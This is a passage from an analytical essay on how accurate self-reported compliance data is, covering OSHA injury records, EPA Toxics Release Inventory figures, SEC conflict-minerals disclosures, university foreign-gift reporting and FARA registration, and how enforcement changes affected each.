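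The Office of Inspector General repeated this estimate in its 2018 audit under a heading that dropped the "perhaps". The evidence for it is suggestive but thin. Massachusetts health officials identified 120 serious amputations from compensation data and found that employers had reported only 38 of them (32%) to OSHA. The auditors also surveyed the 26 states that run their own safety programmes, and nine answered. Two of the nine gave estimates based on compensation claims, one putting the unreported share below 25% and the other at about 50%. Figures like these depend on how well employer reports and compensation data capture the same injuries.

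OSHA enforced the duty to report severe injuries much more vigorously than the duty to file summaries. By the end of April 2017, it had issued 1,865 citations for late reporting, with initial penalties of about $5.2 million. If employers failed to report another 23,000 severe injuries, as the 50% estimate implies, the penalties average about $225 per unreported injury, more than a thousand times the 16 cents per missing summary. The true average is lower, because some of the fines went to employers who reported late and initial penalties often shrink. Even so, the comparison makes it doubtful that a somewhat larger fine would solve the problem of missing yearly summaries.

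Reporting could also lead to an inspection. OSHA carried out 10,475 on-site inspections in response to reports of deaths and severe injuries, covering about 38% of the reports. On the same rough assumptions, an employer who did not report had at most about an 8% chance of a citation. Whether reporting was in an employer's interest therefore depended on what an inspector was likely to find on site.

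In most other cases OSHA let employers investigate the accident themselves. The Office of Inspector General estimated that for 87% of these investigations, OSHA either had no documented justification for letting the employer investigate or closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had fixed the hazard. OSHA did not monitor any of the employers' investigations for accuracy.

### Ignorance and concealment

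The Westat interviews suggest that faulty injury records result mostly from ignorance. Among workplaces that kept logs, 46% said their main record keeper had no formal training, and in construction 83% did. About half of the people who filled in the 2013 survey were doing it for the first time. Many used company files or compensation claims instead of OSHA's forms, and those sources define a work injury differently.

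An undercount is weak evidence of deliberate misreporting, because people who misunderstand the rules can also record too little. In the ankle example, someone who counted missed shifts would record no days away, because the worker was not due in until Monday. Someone who recorded only injuries with compensation claims would leave out some that OSHA counts.

There is also evidence that employers discourage reporting. When OSHA inspectors interviewed workers during the 2009 to 2012 programme, the most important causes of underreporting they identified were fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes. According to Safety+Health's *Disorganization, communication breakdowns lead to inaccurate recordkeeping*, the Washington researchers blamed disorganisation, poor communication and business practices that reward low injury rates. Injuries can then be missing from the log even if the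 employer falsifies nothing, because workers who expect punishment for getting hurt, or whose report would cost their team a bonus, may not tell their supervisor.

Reveal found injuries in Tesla's internal records that were missing from its official logs, so the company clearly knew about them, though this does not show whether someone left them out on purpose. Large workplaces also have less excuse for not knowing the rules, since 85% of them told Westat that they kept logs. It is hard to believe that nobody at a company the size of Amazon had heard of the filing rule, though Amazon might have read the rule differently or filed under another name.

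Reminders and training are cheap ways to reach employers who don't know they have to file, but detecting concealment takes inspectors who talk to workers and look at other records. In 2019, OSHA mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 suspected non-filers and sent nothing to another 193,000. Comparing the two groups' later filing, ideally after choosing the recipients at random, could have shown how much non-filing was due to ignorance. Officials told GAO that some employers filed after getting a postcard, but that OSHA lacked the staff to evaluate the effect.

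### What happened when enforcement changed

Citations for bad records fell sharply after an April 2012 ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. OSHA has six months after a violation to cite an employer. It had treated an unrecorded injury as a violation that continued for the five years an employer must keep its records, so it could cite a missing entry up to about five and a half years later. Volks, a construction company, challenged citations from November 2006 for injuries going back to 2002. The court ruled that the violation happens once, on the last day the employer has to record the injury, and that the six months start then.

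The new limit leaves inspectors little time. If an inspector finds an unrecorded injury from four months ago and needs three months to finish the case, OSHA can no longer issue a citation. OSHA wrote a rule in December 2016 to restore employers' continuing duty to record injuries, but Congress struck it down in April 2017, before OSHA had enforced it.

OSHA cited about 23,200 recordkeeping violations in the seven and a half years before the Volks decision and about 12,500 in the seven and a half years after it. Inspections with five or more such violations fell from 454 to 29, as one would expect if inspectors could no longer look back over years of entries.

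The decision probably does not explain the whole decline in citations. The special recordkeeping programme, which ran from 2009 to 2012, may have inflated the earlier numbers, and citations would have fallen anyway when it ended. The totals also include violations of the severe-injury rule, which rose by almost 400% in 2015 after OSHA widened the rule. Without them, the fall after 2011 was steeper. None of these figures measures the accuracy of the records. Employers may have kept worse records once they could no longer be cited for old omissions, but citations would have fallen whether or not they did.

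OSHA also gave up a cheaper method of enforcement that didn't require inspectors to visit. From 1997 to 2013 it collected summaries through a mailed survey, sent certified letters to a random sample of employers who had not answered, and mailed citations to those who still did not respond. OSHA could do this because its staff checked the list of recipients by hand. When it moved to electronic filing, it dropped the checks as too labour-intensive, and it now says it cannot prove without a visit that a particular workplace owed a summary.

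In 2021, OSHA began a nationwide pilot, checking which suspected non-filers were due for an inspection and alerting the inspectors. GAO reports that citations for not filing rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, that OSHA tripled its reminder postcards, and that more workplaces were filing as a result. GAO does not give a new filing rate, and the postcards and citations increased together, so it is hard to tell which helped.

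Safety Record's *OSHA Form 300A Injury Data* (2026) counts 214,977 filings for 2016 and 398,620 for 2024. These raw totals can include workplaces with no duty to file, so they are not comparable with GAO's estimates. Filing was also rising before the pilot began. Even so, an increase that large suggests that non-filing has fallen since GAO's study. The totals don't show whether the filings are accurate. Of the workplaces that filed for 2024, 42.9% reported no cases.

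The expected penalty has probably risen too, but it is still too small to worry employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Did Your Company Miss the March 2 OSHA Electronic Recordkeeping Deadline*, puts the maximum fine at $16,550 but finds that first-time offenders commonly pay between nothing and about $1,865. If all 369 citations in 2022 had carried a $1,865 fine, the average would have been about $2.65 for each of the roughly 260,000 employers OSHA suspected in 2021 of not filing. Fisher Phillips considers a comprehensive inspection the bigger risk for non-filers. An inspection may cost more, but the chance of one was tiny when GAO examined it.

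The matching programme continues. In a March 2026 memorandum, *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Non-Responder Enforcement Program*, OSHA directors Gilmore and Jillings (2026) told regional offices to expect a weekly list of open inspections at workplaces that appeared not to have filed their 2025 summary. Staff had to confirm that the list identified the right workplace and that the rule covered it. They had until 2 September 2026, six months after the filing deadline, to issue a citation. If the inspection had already closed, they were to take no action.

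Being on the list therefore has no consequences unless OSHA is inspecting the employer for some other reason. The programme also looks only for missing summaries. OSHA now collects Forms 300 and 301 from the most hazardous workplaces, and their case details would help it check whether the totals are plausible, but under the memorandum it will not list employers who fail to send these forms.

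## Are pollution figures accurate when polluters report them themselves?

OSHA mostly failed to collect its injury summaries. For the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of the toxic chemicals that American industrial sites release, the EPA pursues missing reports fairly actively but seldom checks the figures in the reports it receives. This makes the inventory a good place to look for misreporting.

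### Who reports, and where the numbers come from

Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak in 1985. Sites in listed industries with at least ten full-time employees must file a form for every listed chemical they make, process or use above a threshold. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses. The form, due by 1 July of the following year, states how many pounds went into the air, water and land. For 2017, 21,456 sites filed 79,435 forms.

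The law does not require sites to measure their releases. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, a site with suitable monitoring data should use them, and any other site must make "reasonable estimates". It might subtract the amount of a chemical that left in its products from the amount it bought, or use an emission factor, which is an average release for a given industrial process. If the factor is 0.02 pounds per ton and a plant makes 50,000 tons, the plant reports 1,000 pounds, even if leaking valves make its actual releases higher.

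Researchers developed most of these factors decades ago. In 2006, the EPA's inspector general concluded that the factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. A consultant who has worked for both industry and environmental groups told ProPublica that the data were often "80% math and 20% art".

### Prompt filing and few checks

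*Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent Complete* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that sites reported 15.2 billion pounds of releases for 2013 to 2016. Only 70.3 million pounds, or less than 0.5%, arrived after the EPA closed its yearly dataset in mid-October.

That measures lateness, and the audit did not look for sites that never filed. GAO's estimate for injury summaries started from a Census count of workplaces, so it could reveal employers OSHA had never heard from, but nobody made a similar estimate for pollution reports. The EPA does email reminders before the deadline and contact sites that filed last year but not this year, and 800 to 2,000 sites a year filed between July and October.

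The EPA has also inspected sites and penalised some of them. Its *Compliance and Enforcement*, a set of answers that accompanied the 1994 data, lists 5,058 inspections since October 1988, including 612 in fiscal 1995. If about as many sites owed forms then as filed for 2013 (22,264), the agency inspected just under 3% of them in fiscal 1995, about seven times OSHA's overall rate in 2019. The EPA had issued 1,179 civil complaints, almost all against sites that had not reported. ProPublica found the same pattern much later. When the rule requires only a reasonable estimate and nobody has measured the true figure, it is very hard to prove that a company's figure is wrong.

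Because p is high enough to matter and q is close to zero, the three-choice model predicts that firms will file but spend little on getting the numbers right.

The EPA checks figures remotely. Each year it looks for sites whose releases changed sharply, sites that reported identical quantities in successive years, and sites that hold a lot of a volatile chemical but report almost none escaping into the air. Staff then contact these sites, which decide whether their forms need correcting.

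The inspector general found a gap in these checks. Many sites send chemicals to public sewage plants, and the EPA supplies default percentages for estimating how much is then released. If the default is 20%, a site that sends 1,000 pounds reports a release of 200 pounds. Sites may replace the default with a better figure without showing where it came from. They did so for about 35% of transfers from 2014 to 2017, and the changes cut the reported releases by about 19% on net.

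Some of those edits were surely improvements. But in more than 800 cases in 2017, sites that sent the same chemical to the same sewage plant used different percentages for how much of it the plant released. In one case, a site reported that the plant released 37% of its lead, and another reported 100%. The plant's treatment is the same for both, so at least one figure was wrong. Comparing entries in a spreadsheet was enough to find these contradictions, and after the audit the EPA agreed to look for them every year.

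### Testing the first digits

Researchers who cannot inspect a site can still look for odd patterns in its numbers. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many large collections of figures. The expected share of numbers that start with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
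| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Under Benford's law, about 301 of every 1,000 emission figures should start with a 1, 176 with a 2, and only 46 with a 9. A quantity that grows by 10% a year shows why. It starts with a 1 for the roughly 7.3 years it takes to get from 100 to 200, but with a 9 for only the 1.1 years or so it takes to get from 900 to 1,000. The law works best when the figures range from very small to very large. Auditors use it to look for fraud because people who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

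De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with concentrations at nearby EPA monitors. When firms reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always record similar drops. De Marchi and Hamilton also tested whether the first digits of the reported figures followed the expected pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not, and they concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, a book chapter on checking such datasets, adds that these were the two most dangerous chemicals on the list.

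The monitor comparison is the more informative half of this study. But a monitor also picks up traffic, small workshops and everything else upwind, so a factory could halve its emissions and barely change the reading. The digit result does not have that problem, but it does not show whether the plants reported too little or too much.

Two later studies give a more favourable picture. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used a natural experiment that arose in 2001, when the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. Judging by the digits in the reported figures, lead reporting became significantly more accurate afterwards. They called this a puzzle, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They attributed the improvement to firms' investment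 in meeting the rule's specific requirements and to greater public awareness of the dangers of lead.

That is a problem for a simple deterrence account, though the three-choice model can accommodate it. Once a firm has set up a system for tracking lead, an accurate record takes little more work than a guess, so a small q may be enough. The lower threshold may also have improved the fit with Benford's law simply by bringing in much smaller quantities, since a wider range of figures tends to fit better even if nobody becomes more careful.

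Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, tested the total releases reported by 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters. On average, the share of totals starting with each digit differed from the share Benford's Law predicts by only about 0.35 percentage points. They took this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread, but warned that it did not confirm any individual figure. Because they added up all of a site's chemicals, the totals could easily have hidden a problem confined to lead or nitric acid.

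A more basic limit is that data that fit Benford's law still fit it when every figure is multiplied by the same number. Suppose every plant reported exactly half of what it released. Figures that used to start with a 2 or a 3 would now start with a 1. The law predicts that 17.6% of figures start with a 2 and 12.5% with a 3, which add up to the 30.1% it predicts for 1. The other digits work out too, so the test can't detect an emission factor that is too low for a whole industry, which is probably the most important source of error.

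A poor fit to Benford's law does not prove cheating either. In *The Effective Use of Benford's Law to Assist in Detecting Fraud*, Irwin (2015) examined 7,390 reported releases into South Carolina's waters. The match looked close, with 1,284 figures starting with a 2 compared with an expected 1,301. But too many figures started with a 1, and with so many records, a standard statistical test decisively rejected the fit. Irwin lists rounding and incomplete data among the possible causes, alongside fraud, so at best inspectors can use the digits to decide where to look.

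### Measuring the air

Direct measurement finds errors that analysis of the reported digits misses. In 2023 the EPA obtained results from temporary air monitors that it had required 20 industrial plants to install around their perimeters. It had also used the plants' own emission estimates to model the concentrations at the fence. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* compiled 37 comparisons of measured and predicted concentrations, and the measured level was higher in 36 of them. Benzene at a coke works near Pittsburgh was 37 times the predicted level, and vinyl chloride at a Dow plant in Louisiana was 156 times the predicted level.

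These ratios may exaggerate the errors in the companies' estimates. The model might be wrong about the wind, and the Dow plant sits among other chemical works whose emissions also drift past its fence. The EPA acknowledged a discrepancy and said it had not determined the cause. It had chosen plants with miles of leaky pipework, where estimates are hardest, so the results are weaker evidence about a site with a single chimney. But random mistakes would have made some estimates too high, and almost none were.

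Underestimates need not be deliberate. A former EPA inspector told ProPublica that he did not think companies were trying to underestimate, and that accurate figures were impossible without measurement. Companies still have little reason to want better figures. The EPA estimated that fence-line monitoring would cost about $107,000 a year for coke plants, but the owners would then have to find and repair the leaks.

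In 2024 the EPA ordered more than 130 sites to install permanent monitors. In March 2025 it announced it would reconsider those rules, and President Trump later gave about 50 chemical plants two-year exemptions.

### A poisoning that did not happen

Errors can also overstate pollution. In 2016 a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air, up from 164 pounds the year before. In 2017 it reported 5,556 pounds, and the figure stayed near that level for two more years. The EPA assumed that a fifth of the total was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen. When ProPublica mapped cancer risk from industrial air pollution nationwide, the factory appeared to be one of the worst hot spots, with elementary schools downwind.

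The reporter interviewed 39 people, and none had heard of such a release. Boeing had told Oregon's environmental agency that it emitted 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, less than 1/700 of what the federal data implied. The state figure was right. Oregon makes companies submit the calculations behind their figures, and its engineers check them. The federal figure was too high because Boeing had begun counting all the chromium-containing material it bought in its federal forms, and failed to subtract what stayed on the aircraft or in its filters.

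EPA staff noticed the figures in a desk check and asked the factory whether they were accurate. The factory said they were, and the matter apparently ended there. The EPA had reason to doubt that answer, because its own older survey had found that chrome plating shops, including the one at this factory, emitted about a pound of chromium a year on average. Boeing corrected its reports only after the reporter contacted it several times.

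ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 sites that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% said their reports contained errors. Some had typed a number in the wrong place, and others had confused purchases with releases, as Boeing had. The 29% rate can't be applied to all reports, because the journalists had picked sites with alarming numbers, which are more likely to be overstated, and companies are much more willing to correct an overstatement than an understatement. Still, the errors suggest that many large companies had not carefully checked forms that a senior manager had signed.

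How well each check works depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Digit test | EPA's desk checks | Air monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An emission factor is too low across an industry | Misses it | Miss it | Detect it if the plant dominates the local air |
| Many plants invent plausible figures | May detect it | Miss it if the figures change gradually | Detect it only if the true releases are large |
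| One plant counts purchases as releases | Misses it | Detect the jump, but not the cause | Show that the release did not happen |
| A plant copies last year's figure | Misses it | Detect it | Detect it only if its releases changed a lot |

### Did publishing the figures cut pollution?

Even inaccurate figures could be useful if publishing them pushed companies to pollute less. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, who studied how thousands of organisations responded to the inventory, say it is often praised for bringing about significant improvements. Reported releases fell a long way, with little enforcement of accuracy. Neighbours could campaign against the worst sites, and investors could see which companies might face clean-up costs.

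Some evidence supports the claim about investors. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* cites studies by Konar and Cohen and others in which companies' reported emissions fell as their share prices declined. Embarrassed managers may have reduced pollution, but they may also have switched to an estimation method that gave lower figures. A company in trouble also sometimes produces less and so pollutes less.

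The national totals are a poor guide to how much releases fell. Bui points out in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of printed circuit board makers, that the EPA has added industries and chemicals since 1987, which makes the fall look smaller than it was. The reporting thresholds have the opposite effect. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,900. Its use is now below the threshold, so it no longer has to report, and the inventory shows a fall of 3,000 pounds when releases fell by only 100.

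*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this effect might account for up to 40% of the observed decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Ignoring it could put a site in the wrong quarter of a ranking up to 45% of the time. This is a mild form of null compliance because each site works out for itself whether it crossed the threshold, though the EPA asks sites that stop filing to explain why.

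If 40% is the upper limit, then at least 60% of the Massachusetts decline came from something else, and some of that was probably a real reduction. Publicity may not explain all of it, because the state also required facilities to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals. Doshi and colleagues used a cleverer method to isolate the effect of disclosure, studying what happened when the EPA expanded the list of chemicals. But their data still come from the inventory, so they can't distinguish a real reduction from a new estimating method. The studies that used independent monitors are more persuasive, and de Marchi and Hamilton found that some of the reported improvement did not appear in air measurements.

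Measured pollution has fallen sharply around oil refineries, according to ProPublica. About a decade ago, the EPA required them to monitor benzene at their fence lines and act when it exceeded a set level. One New Mexico refinery measured benzene at more than 100 times the predicted concentration, but it met the standard by 2022. The rule combined accurate figures with a duty to fix the problem, so the decline is not evidence that disclosure alone would have been enough.

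### Penalties missing from company filings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, also requires publicly traded American companies to describe certain legal proceedings under environmental law in their filings. They must report any other environmental costs that a reasonable investor would consider important.

In 1998 the EPA reportedly found that 74% of companies were not complying with disclosure requirements, according to a Rose Foundation report cited in Sustainability Reports' *Companies Skirt Disclosure of Environmental Liabilities*. The article describes the missing items both as liabilities over $100,000 and as fines and sanctions over $100,000. The difference matters because the EPA could check filings against its own list of the penalties it imposes, but outsiders have no such list for liabilities that exist only in a company's estimates.

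GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) was much more cautious, concluding that nobody could say how well companies were complying. A company that says little may have no liabilities, may have judged them too small to matter, or may be breaking the rule, and only its internal records would show which. An SEC review of Fortune 500 filings in 2002 had found relatively few environmental problems, but the SEC was reviewing only about 8 to 20% of annual filings each year and kept no record of which problems came up most often.

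The disclosures that companies did make were often close to boilerplate. GAO read the 2003 filings of 20 electric utilities with high carbon dioxide emissions and found that 19 discussed possible limits on greenhouse gases. Most indicated that the effect could be material, but none estimated it in dollars. The SEC did not necessarily require an estimate, and the effect was uncertain, but an investor could not have used these statements to tell the companies apart.

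Penalties should have been much easier to check. At one time the EPA sent the SEC enforcement data every quarter. But the EPA's records identified individual facilities, and the SEC could not easily tell which parent company owned each one. By 2004 the two agencies shared information less often, mostly about particular legal cases.

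## What changes when enforcement is switched off or on?

The SEC also has a disclosure rule that its own staff partly stopped enforcing. In 2010 Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), some of which controlled or taxed mines. It ordered the SEC to make publicly traded companies report on four "conflict minerals" (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold), which are used in products such as phones, cars and jet engines. Companies first filed in 2014. The filings are public and GAO analysed a sample of them for each year until 2023, so we can compare what companies did before and after the staff stopped enforcing part of the rule.

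### Tracing a mineral

A company has up to three steps to take.

1. It decides whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product it makes, or pays someone else to make. If not, it files nothing.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which is a good-faith attempt to find out whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours, or from scrap. Most companies send their suppliers a questionnaire. The company summarises the result on a short form, Form SD.
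3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence. This means tracing where the minerals came from and who handled them, and checking whether they benefited armed groups. The company describes this work in a longer conflict minerals report, which it attaches to the form.

The first step makes null compliance possible because SEC staff consider companies responsible for determining whether the rule applies to them, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023).

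The original rule also required companies to name any products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free" and to obtain a third-party audit of their due diligence. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that requiring the label violated the companies' freedom of speech. SEC staff responded by making the labels optional and requiring an audit only from companies that chose to call a product conflict free.

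On 7 April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, the staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that stopped after the second step. Morrison (2017) reproduced their statement in *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*. The due diligence duty still applied, and staff later told GAO that the commission itself could still enforce it. But Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports no notable regulatory change since the statement. The Volks decision had also weakened enforcement of a duty that remained in force, but here the agency's own staff told every company in advance that it could probably skip due diligence.

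### Most companies kept filing

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) reports how many companies filed each year and estimates how many reached a preliminary answer about origin in the second step. The 2017 filings were the first after the statement.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Change from the year before | Share with a preliminary answer on origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1,321 | | 30% |
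| 2015 | 1,283 | −2.9% | 49% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | −4.1% | 49% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | −5.3% | 53% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | −4.1% | 56% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | −3.0% | 50% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | −2.4% | 58% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | −3.4% | 66% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | −1.6% | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | +1.2% | 63% |

Filings fell by 24% from 2014 to 2022, but the decline began before the statement and slowed afterwards. The largest drop was in 2017. If filings had fallen that year at the average rate of the previous two years, about 1,187 companies would have filed, 22 more than did. SEC officials attributed the long decline to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business practices. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies saw little risk of punishment.

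These counts are a weak test of the statement, because it still expected companies to file the form. A better test is whether companies stopped attaching the longer report. Cooley PubCo (2018), a law firm's blog, reports that only three companies in GAO's sample of 2017 filings cited the statement as a reason for leaving out the report. It also summarises a review of all that year's filings by the research company Development International, which found that 125 companies stopped producing the longer report and 911 still attached it. Of the 125, 95 filed nothing and 30 filed only the form. About one in eight companies therefore dropped the report, but only about 3% filed the form alone, as the statement had invited them to do.

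The companies had less than eight weeks between the statement and the 2017 deadline, and many had probably done most of the work already. But they did not drop due diligence in later years either. GAO estimates that 78% of filers carried it out in 2020, 81% in 2021, 89% in 2022 and 94% in 2023. Each estimate comes from a sample of 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Some of the rise could also come from less diligent companies that stopped filing, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, because the estimated number of companies carrying out due diligence also rose, from about 820 of 1,057 filers in 2020 to about 960 of 1,017 in 2023.

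Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advises on these filings, reports that most companies still attach the longer report. Under the three-choice model, a firm that cares only about fines would not do so.

### Why they carried on

Companies probably keep reporting mainly because of their customers. People in the industry told GAO that companies continue to report because of market pressure and the fear of losing business. Ropes & Gray adds that many private companies, which the rule does not cover, do much of the same work because their customers ask for the data. A supplier that has already collected information for its customers can file a report with little extra effort.

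A shared questionnaire lowers the cost further. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 93% used the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a standard form from an industry group. A supplier can answer many customers with one completed template, and a company can reuse much of last year's report.

The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. That is roughly $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. The committee's leaders want to end the rule, so they had reason to choose a high figure. But if the estimate is even roughly right, companies had paid most of the setup costs before the SEC staff relaxed enforcement, and stopping would have saved only the cost of yearly updates.

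Caution also helps explain why companies keep reporting. Ropes & Gray describes their attitude as not fixing what isn't broken, and notes that companies found the 2017 statement unclear. The commission could reverse its staff's position, and a company that dropped its report might have to explain why to activists and shareholders. Since 2021, some companies have also had to comply with the European Union's own rule on the four minerals.

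Audits were different, because few customers seem to have asked for them. Only 19 companies filed one in 2016, 16 in 2017 and 7 in each of 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 132 companies wrote that they had not filed an audit because of the staff guidance. A company could avoid an audit by not calling its products conflict free. Development International found that 21% of the companies that filed the longer report in 2017 implied that their products were conflict free but explicitly denied having reached that conclusion. Another nine companies used the label without providing the audit. Companies kept the duties that customers cared about or that cost little, and mostly avoided the audit, an expensive check on whether they had carried out their due diligence as described.

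### Were the reports any use?

The reports contained little information under either enforcement policy. Development International found that 43% of the companies filing the longer report in 2017 did not name the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals, the same share as in 2016. The share that did not report the countries of origin rose from 65% to 66%.

GAO's later estimates are no more encouraging. Among companies that carried out due diligence, 53% in 2022 and 62% in 2023 could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. The margins of error are up to 10 points, so this may not be a real increase. Only 3% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. Some of these companies may have bought from well-monitored mines, but a company that found a link to an armed group would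 have had a strong reason to report that it could not tell.

There is good evidence that the question is too hard for companies to answer, even when they try. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, and the smelter can be many companies further up the supply chain. In 2023, 42% of the companies that surveyed their suppliers did not get an answer from all of them, and 43% of all filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate responses. Even a smelter that passes an industry audit may not reveal where it buys its ore, because it considers this commercially sensitive. Some audit programmes publish only a combined list of the countries that supply all their smelters. The US Department of Commerce also could not determine which of the world's smelters had financed armed groups.

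Gold is especially hard to trace because refiners can melt it together with gold from other places, and smugglers can carry it across a border in a pocket. Tin, tantalum and tungsten ores come with rock that can help identify their origin, and workers at approved mines tag the bags. But the campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, pass as approved. About 68% of filers in 2023 used gold, and a company with clear answers for its tin might still have none for its gold. Researchers could test whether this difficulty explains vague filings by comparing companies that use gold with similar companies that do not. If the ones without gold were just as vague, difficulty would be a much weaker excuse.

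Difficulty only partly explains the gaps in companies' reports. The world has a limited number of smelters, and they are much easier to name than mines. The share of companies that left smelters out of their reports fell from 58% to 43% between the 2014 and 2015 reporting years, so many companies could improve quickly. After that, the share stopped falling. People in the industry also told GAO that companies could get better data by contacting smelters directly, but that most don't.

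Some of the answers were obviously wrong. In 2017 companies listed Belgium, Bermuda and Luxembourg among the countries of origin, none of which had known deposits of any of the minerals. Anyone could have caught the error by checking a geological yearbook. More enforcement might have removed careless mistakes and made companies name their smelters, but it could not have made them find the mines, because the rule lets a company report "could not determine" after a reasonable search.

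### Violence in the Congo

GAO also tested whether the rule had reduced violence. Using records of violent events in the eastern DRC from July 2004 to December 2022, its economists compared territories the rule was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less. They controlled for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in a given month, and factors such as mineral prices and rainfall.

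The study found no evidence that violence had fallen. Instead, the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a month rose by between 43% and 95% from its level before July 2010. One explanation is that the rule made tin, tantalum and tungsten less profitable for armed groups, so they fought over gold. Most of the gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule doesn't cover.

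The SEC objected that GAO's analysis was flawed and wrongly inferred causation, that the violence data had serious gaps, and that GAO had left out studies with different results. It also complained that GAO had blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the 2010 law. GAO had started its "after" period in July 2010, four years before any company filed, because companies and governments began to react as soon as the law passed. GAO made changes, ran more tests, and reported that the main findings held.

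GAO's most affected territories include those in three provinces where the Congolese president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011. A mining ban can drive unemployed miners into militias whether or not American companies file disclosures, and GAO's method cannot fully separate the ban's effects from those of the disclosures. Its results are therefore better evidence about the whole political response to the minerals trade than about the disclosures. GAO cites one study, by Baik and colleagues (2024), that used the first filings in 2014 as its starting point. In territories with an average number of mines, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines. That fits the idea that armed groups moved, and suggests that the disclosures had some effect.

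A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading about the effects of the SEC staff's 2017 relaxation. Recorded battles in the eastern DRC rose from 277 in 2016 to 1,450 in 2021, but GAO attributes the increase partly to shifting alliances and the growth of two armed groups, and most companies were still filing their reports.

GAO's 2024 study was its last under the 2010 law, so its yearly series ends with the 2023 filings. The rule may end too. *H. R. 7085* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which a committee sent to the full House in March 2026, would repeal it, and in June the House Financial Services Committee's leaders asked President Trump to end, revise or waive it. Repeal would test whether habit and customer pressure keep companies filing better than the 2017 statement did, because companies would no longer have any legal reason to file.

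### When enforcement arrives

American universities are an example of the opposite change. Since 1986, federal law has required them to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year, but for decades the Education Department did little to enforce it. In February 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined payments from the Chinese government agency behind Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. Nearly 70% of the American schools that received more than $250,000 from the agency had not properly reported the money.

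The department began opening investigations a few months later. In October 2020 it credited them with prompting universities to disclose about $6.5 billion in previously unreported foreign money. Unlike the manufacturers, universities already had the information in their own accounts, so a credible threat could get them to disclose it quickly.

The $6.5 billion includes money from earlier years, and the more detailed online reporting system that the department introduced in 2020 could have raised the totals by itself, so the figure doesn't measure how much compliance improved. Enforcement later lost priority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to step it up again. The department soon opened investigations of Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley. If universities now report more, part of the increase may be new money rather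 than better compliance.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for foreign governments, parties or companies to register with the Justice Department. The department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases under the act between 1966 and 2015. Enforcement increased during the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2017 the firms of Michael Flynn and Paul Manafort, both former advisers to Trump, registered for work they had already finished. Manafort's firm disclosed about $17 million from a Ukrainian political party for work that had ended years earlier. Prosecutors charged Manafort that October.

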